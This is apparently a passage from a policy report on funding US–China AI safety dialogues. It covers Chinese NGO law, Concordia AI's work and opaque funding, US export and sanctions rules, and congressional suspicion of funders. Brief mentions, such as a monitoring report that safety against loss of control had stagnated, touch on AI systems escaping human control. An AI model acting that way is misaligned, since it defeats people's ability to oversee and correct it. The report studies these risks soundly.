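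People in the field also disagree about whether a dialogue's subject matters. An article in China-US Focus on nuclear and strategic talks argues that the process "can often be more significant than the outcome" and that interruptions do harm. Founders Pledge agrees only that the process matters for building trust, and tells funders to choose dialogues by the importance of their topics. A funder who agrees with Founders Pledge should be ready to stop funding a friendly dialogue that no longer addresses serious risks.

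Nearly all of this evidence comes from organisations with a stake in whether dialogue is seen as worth funding. Brookings and CSIS organise dialogues, Founders Pledge funds them, and one of its grants went to a RAND project that included talks with Chinese and Russian experts.

### Leaving the talking to governments

A funder could also pay only for research on China, and the return of official talks has strengthened the case for this. In September 2026 the two governments discussed AI during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that they agreed later that month to set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).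 If officials are already meeting, a private meeting adds less. Research also avoids many of the risks of dialogue. A scholar who reads Chinese regulations in Washington reveals nothing to a foreign delegation, and other scholars can check published work more easily than remarks made in a closed meeting.

Edelman's point about time is a partial reply. Officials who meet twice a year still need someone to work out the details, and Hass's account of Geneva shows what can happen when nobody has done so. But a research institute can also write a 50-page study, so his point supports funding research as much as funding dialogue.

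The better argument for funding dialogue rather than research is that research on China informs only one side. A Western report on Chinese regulation may help an American official, but it is unlikely to change anyone's priorities in Beijing. Founders Pledge says dialogue is one of the few ways for philanthropists to influence policy in a closed society, where paying local policy groups may be illegal, unwise or distasteful. It considers this its strongest argument for Track II dialogue. It also thinks meetings compare well on cost with the research projects, roundtables and op-eds that advocates use to reach the same decision-makers.

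The choice between funding dialogue and funding research depends largely on whom the funder wants to influence. Research is the safer choice for a funder who mainly wants US policymakers to understand China better. A funder who wants Chinese institutions to take AI risks more seriously has few alternatives to dialogue, and will probably also need some research to know whom to invite.

### Questions of fact that divide the camps

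Most of the case for funding dialogue instead of research depends on the Chinese participants being able to reach decision-makers. Founders Pledge expected them to have little influence, but changed its mind after reading about the Soviet Union, where a scientist who could reach the general secretary sometimes prevailed over the military and its industries. China has a similar party structure, and power there has become more concentrated under Xi Jinping. However, CSIS reports that Chinese experts take a professional risk when they offer new ideas that officials have not asked for, and that many are turning their attention to other countries. Organisers can look for signs of influence, such as whether officials attend and whether the other Chinese guests defer to an AI safety scientist or ignore her.

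**Does anything sensitive pass between the two sides?** One person told Founders Pledge that Chinese intelligence collectors fill some dialogues, which shows that China is interested but not that it has learned anything valuable. McGuire lists smuggled chips and distillation (training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities) as the ways China takes American AI technology, and does not mention conversations between experts. He worries that Beijing will use dialogue to bargain for chips, which Track II participants cannot provide.

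Official demand for unofficial advice may depend a good deal on who is in office. Before Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023, Pentagon and White House officials asked a group of retired American officers to sound out Beijing during a visit, according to The Wire China (2024). A participant in a dialogue on AI told DefenseScoop (2024) that without such talks AI probably would not have been among the leaders' deliverables. More recently, participants from both countries told CSIS that their governments were less interested in new ideas. A Brookings paper likewise finds that policy experts in both capitals see diminishing value in negotiation, with President Trump as an important exception.

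**Pressure and talks can take place together.** In September 2026, NPR reported, Washington was accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models and threatening sanctions while the unofficial meetings continued. McGuire wants both, so the dispute is over whether talks gradually weaken the pressure. Official talks are the place to watch for that, because the September trade consultations covered both AI and tariff cuts. If Washington relaxes its chip controls in return for promises on AI safety, that will be good evidence for the critics' fear.

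## Chinese limits on foreign money and the case of Concordia AI

The Overseas NGO Law is the main legal obstacle for foundations that want to fund work to influence Chinese institutions. It took effect on 1 January 2017 and governs what foreign nonprofits may do in mainland China. According to NPC Observer's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Managing the Activities*, the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, drafted the law, and the legislature's standing committee passed it with one vote against. ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law* connects it to a group of security laws from 2014 to 2016 and concludes that the government treats foreign nonprofits as "a security issue first and a civil society issue second".

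The law covers foundations and think tanks as well as charities. Article 9 of the English translation, Beijing Public Security Bureau's *中华人民共和国境外非政府组织境内活动管理法* (2018), requires them to register an office in mainland China or file papers for a temporary activity before operating there. A nonprofit that does neither also may not "entrust or finance, or covertly entrust or finance" anyone else to operate there on its behalf. The translation uses the 2016 text, which the legislature amended in November 2017, but a summary of the amended law by China Justice Observer, a legal website, includes the same ban.

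### Opening an office

To open an office, a foundation first needs an official sponsor, known in the law as an "organization in charge of operations". The police publish directories of eligible sponsors. The foundation must have been active abroad for more than two years, and its founding documents must state a purpose that benefits the public.

Once a sponsor agrees, the foundation has 30 days to apply to the police. It submits the sponsor's letter, proof of premises, evidence of where its money comes from, and the CV of the person who will run the office, with proof or a statement that this person has no criminal record. The police have 60 days to decide and may ask experts to assess the application.

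A registered office must then open a Chinese bank account and use it for all its spending in the mainland. By the end of each year it must give its sponsor a plan for the next year's projects and spending, and it sends the approved plan to the police. Early in the new year it reports on the past year's work, with accounts audited by a firm in mainland China, and publishes the report on a police website.

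Finding a sponsor is probably the hardest step for a funder of AI safety. The law does not require any official body to sponsor a foreign nonprofit. A sponsor has to comment on the reports of the nonprofit's office, supervise its work and help the police investigate it if something goes wrong. A ministry would be taking on these duties for a foundation whose aims it may distrust. Coefficient Giving's staff, for example, have written publicly that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI.

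A dialogue's subject could also be a problem. Article 3 lists the fields in which foreign nonprofits may work, including science, education, health and the economy, but not defence or foreign policy. Article 5 forbids them to finance "political activities", a term the law does not define. A workshop on testing AI models could count as science, but a dialogue on AI and nuclear weapons would be harder to fit into any of the listed fields.

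### Filing for a single activity

Suppose an American foundation without a Chinese office wants to pay for a three-day workshop at a state university in Beijing. Article 16 allows four kinds of Chinese partner: state organs, people's organisations (official bodies such as the trade union federation), public institutions and social organisations. The university qualifies as a public institution. A company would not qualify. The two would then go through these steps:

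1. The foundation and the university sign a written agreement.
2. The university obtains whatever approval the state requires of it.
3. Fifteen days before the workshop, the university files the agreement and the approval with the local police, along with the workshop's purpose, place, dates, costs and sources of money.
4. The foundation pays the money into the university's bank account. The university accounts for it separately and spends it only on the workshop.
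5. Within 30 days of the end, they report to the police in writing on what they did and how they spent the money.

The filing does not need police approval, but the police must tell the university to stop if they believe the workshop breaks Article 5. That article also bans anything that harms China's "national and social interests", so the police have wide discretion.

A filing covers at most one year, after which the partners must file again. The Ford Foundation's 2021 grant to Beijing Grandview ran for eighteen months, so a funder without an office would have had to file twice for the same work. The rules suit a single event much better than general support because the filing must describe a particular activity.

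People in China bear most of the personal risk if a grant breaks the law. The police can confiscate the money and, in serious cases, detain those directly responsible for up to ten days. Chinese recipients who knowingly take part face the same penalties. The foundation may be unable to work in China for five years, but an American grant officer who stays at home is unlikely to be detained.

### Other ways to pay

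A foundation can still support exchanges with China without registering or filing, although the law does not list safe ways to do so. The law does not define "activity", so whether a foundation must register or file depends largely on how the police interpret the word.

The safest option is to meet outside mainland China, where the law does not apply. The organiser can then pay for everyone's travel and lodging without sending money to a Chinese institution. But Chinese guests still need permission to attend, and busy officials are less likely to join for an afternoon. The law could also apply if the foundation paid a Chinese group to prepare for the meeting or continue its work in China.

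For a meeting in Beijing or Shanghai, a foundation could limit its funding to the foreign participants, whose flights and briefings involve no grant to anyone in China. However, if an American nonprofit sets the agenda and runs the sessions, the police could reasonably regard the meeting as the nonprofit's own activity, regardless of who paid for the hotel.

The Chinese host could also cover its own costs. This avoids a transfer and gives the host a reason to take the meeting seriously. But it also gives the host more control over the guest list and topics, and the foundation cannot rescue the meeting if the host loses interest.

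It is riskier for a foundation to buy a service from a Chinese company, such as a translation or a set of safety tests. Even at the market price, the ban on covert financing could apply if the contract is a disguised grant.

Universities have some extra freedom because Article 53 leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese schools, academic organisations, and research institutes in science and engineering to separate state regulations. An American foundation could therefore support an American university that already works with a Chinese one. But foundations and think tanks fall under the main law, and a university that merely passed their money along might be helping them evade it.

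Of these, a meeting in a third country seems the best choice for a funder that wants to control the agenda and keep its Chinese guests out of legal trouble. It is less useful for building an organisation in Beijing, which has to pay salaries and rent every month.

### Secrets, travel and suspicion of "safety"

Chinese guests also have to worry about the Counter-Espionage Law, which China revised in 2023 to cover not just state secrets and intelligence but also other documents and data that bear on national security and interests. The wording is so broad that a researcher may not know in advance whether it covers unpublished test results. Knight and Singer's rule of sharing test methods but not results would help protect Chinese participants too.

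Travel can also be difficult. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. A delegation from Concordia AI still went to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco in October 2026 to brief its staff, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026). But people who build models for a Chinese company may well be more cautious about visiting than people who study safety.

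Many in China also suspect that "AI safety" is a pretext for holding the country back. The former US diplomat Jay Kimmel, writing in ChinaTalk, cites a recent opinion piece in Chinese state media that accused Washington of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. This suspicion affected the official talks from the start. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former Biden administration official says that Beijing first gave the idea of AI talks "a cold shoulder", partly because it was unhappy about export controls. Beijing agreed after seeing that other countries wanted the two powers to lead and that it had little to lose by talking.

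The grievance persisted at the 2026 World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, where people the Asia Society met complained more about export controls and American blacklists of Chinese companies than about tariffs, according to its *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Several argued that the chip controls make AI less safe because laboratories short of computing power have less of it for testing. American organisers should expect to hear this argument. It serves the interests of the people making it, but testing does use computing power.

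Proposals to slow down AI arouse particular suspicion in China. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, made one in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Yet later that month, during his visit to Washington, Xi Jinping said that AI must stay under human control. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) argues that Beijing wants an equal say when countries set AI standards. If that is right, Chinese participants may be willing to discuss loss of control but not a pause that would preserve an American lead.

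Cai Cuihong, a scholar of AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, set out terms of this kind in May 2026. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises her three conditions for cooperation:

- **Reciprocity:** the two countries should exchange incident reports and testing methods in both directions. China would not accept "being folded passively" into review systems that the United States defines alone.
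- **Bounded scope:** talks should stick to serious dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of control and AI in nuclear command. Washington should not use them to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.
- **Openness:** poorer countries should take part, so that a few technological powers do not make the rules for everyone.

Cai does not speak for the government, but organisers can check their plans against her conditions. A project in which Americans tested Chinese models and kept their own results private would fail the first. A meeting about stopping the spread of open models would probably fail the second, even if the organisers sincerely feared misuse. The third is harder to meet in a dialogue limited to two countries.

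Other Chinese experts sounded more willing to cooperate, though hardly more ambitious. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (Tsinghua CISS) called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and preferred narrow projects, such as joint exercises and a shared vocabulary for AI risks, which are small enough for foundations to afford.

### Concordia AI's work

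Concordia AI is the kind of organization a foreign funder might hope to find in China, but it is hard to establish who funds it. Its founder, Brian Tse, has worked with AI groups in both the US and China. He studied at Tsinghua, Harvard and the University of Hong Kong, and wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*. He was previously an investment banker at J.P. Morgan, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025). He said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Chinese AI* that he advised OpenAI around 2019 on how to release GPT-2, an early language model. He then returned to Beijing, where he helped the Beijing Academy of AI write ethical principles, and founded Concordia around that time.

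Much of Concordia's early work brought Western ideas to Chinese readers. In a reply to jskatt's question, *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*, a Concordia analyst described what they called China's first lecture series on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The speakers included Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, and Concordia translated English articles to advertise the series.

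Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that Concordia now does three kinds of work. It sits on national standards committees and advises government bodies. It helps AI companies and laboratories write safety policies, and with the Shanghai AI Laboratory it wrote a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. It also organises and attends international meetings. Kwan Yee Ng, one of its managers, handles its part in Track II dialogues on AI, according to AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*.

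Concordia AI's English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covers Chinese regulation, research and companies for foreign readers. It had more than 700 subscribers by early 2024, including people in governments and AI laboratories. A small readership like this could matter more than a large general one, because few Western officials can read Chinese policy documents themselves.

Concordia also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests models for dangerous behaviour and publishes the results. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July, and in August it reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. The two reports may not be directly comparable because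 of the change of version.

The launch took place at WAIC, China's largest AI gathering, which has strong political backing. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks in 2025, when Concordia held its own safety forum there. In 2026 Xi attended the conference for the first time. Speakers at Concordia's forum that year included the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises the government on AI. A foreign nonprofit would struggle to get its own forum at the conference.

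### Who pays for Concordia

Concordia calls itself a social enterprise, an organisation that does business for a social purpose. The term does not establish its legal status, and social enterprises are not among the four kinds of partner listed in the Overseas NGO Law. Concordia was previously named Concordia Consulting and earns consulting fees, which suggests that it is a company. If so, a foundation without a Chinese office could not use it as the partner for a temporary activity and would need an eligible institution instead.

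Concordia AI's public statements about its finances are brief. In *AI Safety in China #1*, it described itself as independent and "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political groups". In 2024 it disclosed that it had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and acknowledged a potential conflict of interest. It did not name the companies or state the amounts.

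Neither statement mentions foundations, so Concordia has neither confirmed nor denied taking foreign grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's incomplete lists for 2024 and 2025 do not include Concordia. A foreign grant would not contradict its claim to independence from governments or necessarily be illegal. But Concordia would have good reason not to disclose one, since American support could make Chinese officials less willing to listen.

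Concordia AI also has a presence in Singapore. Its job advertisement for a *Research Manager/Researcher, International AI Governance* sought someone who would spend at least half the year there and mentioned work with a Singaporean foundation that promotes AI testing. Foreign money spent on work in Singapore would fall outside the Chinese law, but money passed through Singapore to pay for work in Beijing might count as covert financing. There is no evidence that Concordia has used foreign money in either way.

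Concordia's newsletter of 15 October 2026 lists "AI safety funding" among its topics. Five days later, the business news site EconoTimes published *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), which cites Concordia's count of 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025. The article adds that most of the research groups are at universities and that broad figures for donations do not show how much reaches independent researchers. EconoTimes is not a strong source, but the gap it describes is plausible. If Chinese universities pay for most safety research, foreign foundations may be most useful to people outside the universities, who are also the hardest to pay legally.

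### Influence and independence

Foreign funders want Chinese partners whom officials will listen to, and those are usually people who already work closely with the state. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that technology and policy circles are "quite intertwined" in Chinese cities, unlike in the United States, where he sees a large gap between Silicon Valley and Washington. His organisation advises the government, helps write standards and works with a leading laboratory, but is not a government body.

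People close to the Chinese state can still raise serious risks. In 2021 Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun, two scientists on a committee that advises on national AI policy, published an article with colleagues about the dangers of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks. The article drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Gao had briefed Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018. Late in 2023 he warned in Party newspapers that such systems could lead to human extinction, a warning that few foreign experts could have put before the same readers.

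It is harder to tell when such people are giving their own opinion, because someone who needs official permission to travel and hopes to keep a committee seat has reasons to avoid contradicting the government. Silence at a dialogue may therefore mean agreement, caution or lack of interest. Institutions also vary in their ties to the state. Tsinghua is a public university. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute has hosted the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* classifies it as a state-backed laboratory.

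Concordia's published work is some reason to trust its technical judgment. It has tested whether DeepSeek's models refuse dangerous requests about biology, and in September 2026 it asked in its newsletter whether China's practice of releasing its best models openly is safe. Concordia would probably have chosen easier subjects if it existed only to reassure foreigners.

These examples are weaker evidence of Concordia's political independence. The Chinese government regulates AI companies, so criticizing their models does not necessarily offend it. Concordia also earns fees from companies in the industry it evaluates, and outsiders cannot check whether any of its clients make the models it tests. American safety groups that take money from AI companies have a similar conflict of interest, but they do not depend on a government that restricts what they can publish.

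A foundation can address some of this by asking for information Concordia has not published, such as a list of its major clients and their share of its income. It could also compare what a partner publishes in Chinese with what it tells foreigners in English. The foundation would need to check the partner's influence separately, because a seat on a committee does not guarantee it. The Asia Society found in 2026 that Chinese regulators still focused mainly on controlling information and politically sensitive content, and that the leading laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance.

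## Suspicion in Washington and what it does to grants

American law leaves foundations fairly free to pay for talks with Chinese experts, but the political risk is harder to judge. In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress questioned more than twenty nonprofits and universities about Chinese influence. Anyone who makes or receives a China-linked grant has to guess whether Congress might question them too.

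### What the law restricts

The Treasury Department keeps a sanctions list of people and organisations that Americans generally may not do business with. Without a licence, a grantee cannot pay a listed institute, hire its conference hall or fly its director to a meeting. The ban also covers any firm at least half owned by listed parties, so an organiser has to check the venue's owners as well as the guest list.

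The Commerce Department's Entity List is narrower. Americans need a licence to send a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by the export rules, but they may still meet its staff. In March 2025 the department listed the Beijing Academy of AI, which had co-hosted one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety a year earlier. A cautious lawyer may still advise organisers against inviting the academy's scientists.

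A conversation can also count as an export. If an American engineer explains controlled technology to a visiting Chinese scientist in Boston, the rules treat the explanation as an export to China. Published information is exempt, whether it appeared in a journal, on a public website or at a conference open to anyone interested. The rules also exempt most research that scientists intend to publish and have not agreed to keep confidential.

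Under the export rules, presenting work at a closed dialogue does not count as publishing it. Suppose an American engineer gives a talk on testing whether an AI model helps people make pathogens. She needs no licence if she keeps to a published paper, even with the academy's staff in the room. If she describes her employer's unpublished method over dinner, the exemption for published work does not apply, and the employer's lawyers would have to work out whether the rules control that method. Much of what participants discuss, such as hotlines and definitions, is not technology under these rules. Organisers can avoid most of the problem by asking speakers to use only published work.

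Two other laws concern Americans who deal with foreign governments. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people to register with the Justice Department if they do political work in the United States at a foreign party's request or direction. A participant who tells a senator what she learned in Beijing probably doesn't have to register, but one who lobbies the senator because a Chinese institute asked her to may have to. The Logan Act of 1799 forbids private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments over disputes with the United States unless the U.S. government authorizes them. People now mostly use it to accuse their opponents, and prosecutors have obtained only two indictments under it, both before the Civil War, and no convictions.

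Congress may add further limits if it passes the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act, which the House Select Committee on China supports. The bill would restrict federally funded research with organisations on government lists. On 13 October 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, released a report defending the bill against objections that it would harm academic freedom and burden universities. The committee also published more than 700 pages of investigators' records, including cases of scientists who had not disclosed Chinese appointments (House Select Committee on China, *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research*, 2026). The committee's announcement names no AI safety dialogue or foundation.

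The bill covers only federal money, so it would not stop a private grant. But a university scientist who depends on federal funds might still turn down a privately funded project with a listed institute, to avoid having to prove that the two kinds of money never mixed.

A second proposal could affect private money directly. In July 2026 the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, took up bills that would make tax-exempt groups disclose foreign funding (Cohn, 2026, *House Republicans target tax-exempt groups with latest bills*). Most of the money for US–China AI talks is American, but some comes from Jaan Tallinn, who is Estonian, and the Minderoo Foundation, which is Australian. American organisers might have to report such gifts, depending on the final text.

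### Whom Congress has named

The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) logs congressional inquiries in *Investigations of US Nonprofits*. The entries from July 2025 to October 2026 do not mention any AI safety dialogue, Coefficient Giving, or the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The log is not exhaustive. For example, it omits a July 2026 request to the Justice Department from six House members, which the Office of Representative Gooden (2026) published. The table lists the actions most closely related to the subject.

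| Date | Who acted | What they did | AI safety dialogue or funder named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Senate Judiciary Committee | Questioned the Gates, Ford and Rockefeller Brothers foundations about alleged funding of the Chinese Communist Party and its allies | Ford, which has funded general US–China dialogues |
| 8 April 2026 | Chairmen of Ways and Means and the Select Committee | Asked the tax authority to examine groups with alleged Party ties | No |
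| 20 April 2026 | Select Committee | Questioned the US Heartland China Association about Party influence | No |
| 10 June 2026 | Senator Tom Cotton | Asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on AI infrastructure | No, but he criticised a Senate panel on AI risk |
| 21 July 2026 | Representative Lance Gooden and five others | Asked the Justice Department to check AI advocacy for foreign agents | No |
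| 23 September 2026 | Chairmen of Ways and Means and the Select Committee | Asked the tax authority to investigate groups opposing data centres | No |
| 13 October 2026 | Select Committee | Defended the SIRA Act | No |

The September request came from Moolenaar and Jason Smith, the chairman of Ways and Means. They alleged that the Party was using tax-exempt groups and social media against American data centres (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*). Much of the suspicion concerns groups funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai. Smith said investigators had "tracked down Chinese money" in groups organising the protests (NOTUS, *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*).

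That accusation does not fit dialogue grants well, because most of the money goes from American foundations to American nonprofits. But members of Congress have also objected to spending in the other direction. The Senate's questions to Ford concerned money it had allegedly given to the Party and its allies. In August 2026, three senators and a representative asked for an investigation of California's dealings with China and mentioned the Hewlett Foundation among the nonprofits that had funded or arranged those dealings. That is close to a complaint about a foundation paying for talks, although the talks were not about AI safety.

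A dialogue organiser might face an inquiry like the one into the Heartland association. The Select Committee asked the association for details of all its programmes in China or with Chinese organisations, its agreements with Chinese partners, its foreign funding and its communications with certain US officials. Answering could take a small nonprofit months, and Chinese guests might stop speaking freely if they thought a committee would read the notes.

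The House Ways and Means Committee has also scrutinized fiscal sponsorship. In May 2026 it raised the concern that foreign influence could pass through three Singham-linked groups to the projects they sponsor. In July it subpoenaed documents about the groups' sponsorships involving foreigners. The Oxford China Policy Lab, which is based in Britain, receives grants through a California charity. This is an ordinary arrangement, but it could now look suspicious to a hostile reader.

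A dialogue organiser that lost its tax-exempt status would struggle to raise foundation money. Smith and Moolenaar had already asked the tax authority in April to look at groups linked to Chinese influence operations, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairmen Smith, Moolenaar Call on IRS to Examine CCP-Linked Organizations* (2026). In August the New York Post reported that Treasury officials were planning to revoke the status of left-leaning groups, including George Soros's Open Society Foundations. Senators objected in a letter on the Senate Finance Committee (2026) website, noting that federal law forbids senior executive officials to request an audit of a particular taxpayer. That ban does not apply to members of Congress.

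### The Sanders panel

The closest thing to a public test of American attitudes to AI safety dialogue was a 75-minute discussion of AI as a threat to human survival, which Senator Bernie Sanders held in the Capitol on 29 April 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), the speakers included Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. The Chinese experts Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University joined online. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reports that Xue acknowledged the two countries were rivals but called for "safe zones" for cooperating on safety.

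Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had attacked Sanders beforehand for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", Responsible Statecraft reported. The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, according to the newsletter Pekingnology. Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could sit down together (Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026)).

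Three weeks later the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes bitcoin and American computing power, made the panel part of a larger accusation. *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) called the event the "culmination of an influence campaign" by Chinese state media, Singham's network and foreign billionaires. Its case against Zeng and Xue rests on their official posts and their appearances in Chinese state media. These are reasonable things to tell an audience, but they do not show that either man joined a campaign against data centres. The paper also wrongly places a television interview with Xue less than three months before the panel, when by its own account the gap was fourteen months.

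The accusation still reached Congress. Cotton (2026) cited the institute's work when he asked for a Justice Department investigation. He described two of the four panellists as "Chinese government affiliates" and Tsinghua as a "crown jewel" of China's effort to put civilian research to military use. Gooden's group also cited the institute's work, and asked whether organisations that campaign or lobby on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under FARA. That category would be broad, since many groups that study China take a position on export controls.

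Neither the institute nor Cotton named a dialogue series or a funder of AI safety, but the people and institutions they attacked also take part in work that foundations support. Xue spoke at Concordia AI's forum in Shanghai that summer, and Tsinghua hosts the Chinese side of the Brookings talks. If sitting on a panel with Xue is grounds for suspicion, paying for a meeting with him could be too. The institute does accept that the two governments may one day have to negotiate over AI safety, but it objects to foreign influence on the American debate before then.

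### Criticism of the funders

Coefficient Giving has been attacked for different reasons. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks whose salaries were funded by Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. The main concern it raised was that the fellows would push fears of an AI apocalypse ahead of other problems, which would benefit large AI companies.

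Three years later, the Washington Examiner published similar criticism in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), which argued that allies of the AI company Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI. Coefficient Giving can expect more such criticism as its ties to Anthropic's staff grow. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls it a favourite of Anthropic executives and predicts that it will handle much of the new money they give away.

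Coefficient Giving's founders and early staff also sympathised with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that this had put the organisation years ahead on AI safety and "also made it a target". Alexander Berger, its chief executive, said the movement's name had "a lot of baggage".

These critics accuse the funders of serving billionaires or AI companies, while the congressional letters are about Chinese influence. A hostile investigator could easily combine the two complaints by pointing out that a foundation with fellows in Congress also pays for meetings with advisers to the Chinese government. None of the letters and articles described here makes that connection, so any effect on dialogue grants is an inference.

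It is plausible, because the possible loss is so much larger than the grant. Coefficient Giving expects to give away about $2 billion in 2026, and its two recorded grants to the Safe AI Forum came to less than 0.1 per cent of that. If such a small grant made congressional staff unwilling to listen to any group Coefficient Giving supports, the damage could far exceed what the dialogue was likely to achieve. A funder might therefore refuse a good proposal even if it thought a scandal unlikely. Coefficient Giving's public view that democracies should stay ahead in AI gives it some protection, because it makes the organisation harder to portray as friendly to Beijing.

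### Signs of a chill

Kwan Yee Ng, who handles Concordia AI's part in Track II dialogues, told Reuters in May 2026 that "getting senior Western figures to engage directly with China" on AI had become increasingly difficult. Her remark appears in Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*.

Ng did not say why. Senior people might fear Congress, but they might also be too busy, worry about China's counter-espionage law or doubt that the meetings achieve much. She spoke of Westerners, not only Americans, so Washington may not be the whole explanation. Her job does give her direct knowledge of who accepts invitations.

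The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rule excluding charities in countries considered adversarial to the US is firmer evidence that geopolitics affects grants. The rule's wording does not show whether the fund was worried about Congress, the law or the use of its money.

Organisers may also be choosing their words more carefully. Yaqi Li writes in China Focus that the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and that an international network of such institutes dropped "safety" from its name that December. An American organiser who wants an official's attention now has good reason to talk about security and standards rather than safety. Grant applications are private, so it is hard to know whether anyone has rewritten one for this reason.

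The dialogues have continued. Li argues that research cooperation between the two countries intensified after Trump returned to office, and cites a workshop that Safe AI Forum researchers attended at Fudan University in March 2026. He also observes that the Americans who attend Track II talks and those who brief Congress on AI belong to largely separate professional circles. This may have kept the talks from drawing attention, but it may also leave organisers with few allies in Congress if someone attacks them.

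### How organisers protect themselves

Many organisers present their meetings as international rather than as talks between two rivals. The International Dialogues on AI Safety include scientists from several countries, and Li suggests holding meetings in third countries. Singapore, for example, hosted a conference in April 2025 that led to a statement of research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries. A broader guest list makes it harder to describe a meeting as a private deal with Beijing, but it does not always satisfy critics. Critics of the Sanders panel concentrated on its two Chinese speakers and ignored Krueger's Canadian university.

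Having several funders also helps, because a critic of effective altruism will find less to attack in a dialogue that the Packard Foundation supports too. Founders Pledge favours money from neutral countries, which works in Beijing but can backfire in Washington. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, for example, treats Swiss and British donations as foreign interference. The safest mix is probably several American foundations with different interests, plus a smaller foreign contribution that the organiser discloses.

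Briefing officials before and after a meeting gives the government a chance to object and makes the organiser look less like it is conducting its own diplomacy. Li argues that Washington should treat unofficial talks as "intelligence, not concession" and invite participants to brief policymakers. This argument is effective in Congress, but organisers would alarm their Chinese guests by making it too publicly. Briefings also create a record. The Select Committee asked the Heartland association for this kind of correspondence, so an organiser should be able to show that its briefings were its own idea and not a Chinese partner's.

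A published statement shows outsiders what the participants agreed to and reduces suspicion that they made secret promises. It does not reveal their private conversations, however, and opponents can quote it. The Bitcoin Policy Institute used Xue's public call for "safe zones" against him. An organiser could reduce suspicion further by also publishing the guest list, the funders and the rules on technical information, although some Chinese experts might then stay away.

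### After the governments began talking

Ng thought a positive signal from the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi could make Western figures more willing to take part. The two leaders agreed to official talks on AI, but pressure from Congress continued. Cotton wrote to the Justice Department in June, and Gooden's group did the same in July. Smith and Moolenaar made their request to the tax authority in September, the same month the two governments discussed AI and agreed to meet regularly.

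Official talks probably give private dialogues some protection within the executive branch. Bessent, who had scolded Sanders for listening to Chinese experts, was announcing an AI dialogue with China by November. It would be awkward for his department to treat talking itself as disloyal. But his complaint in April was about foreigners advising Americans on regulation, so he could defend his own negotiations and still object to private dialogues. Officials with their own channel may also see less need for outsiders.

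A few signs suggest that contact has become easier, such as Concordia AI's visit to OpenAI in October 2026. But Concordia briefed staff there, and Ng's difficulty was with senior figures. Organisers could provide better evidence by publishing how many Americans they invite to each meeting, how many decline and why, without naming anyone.

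## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and their joint statements

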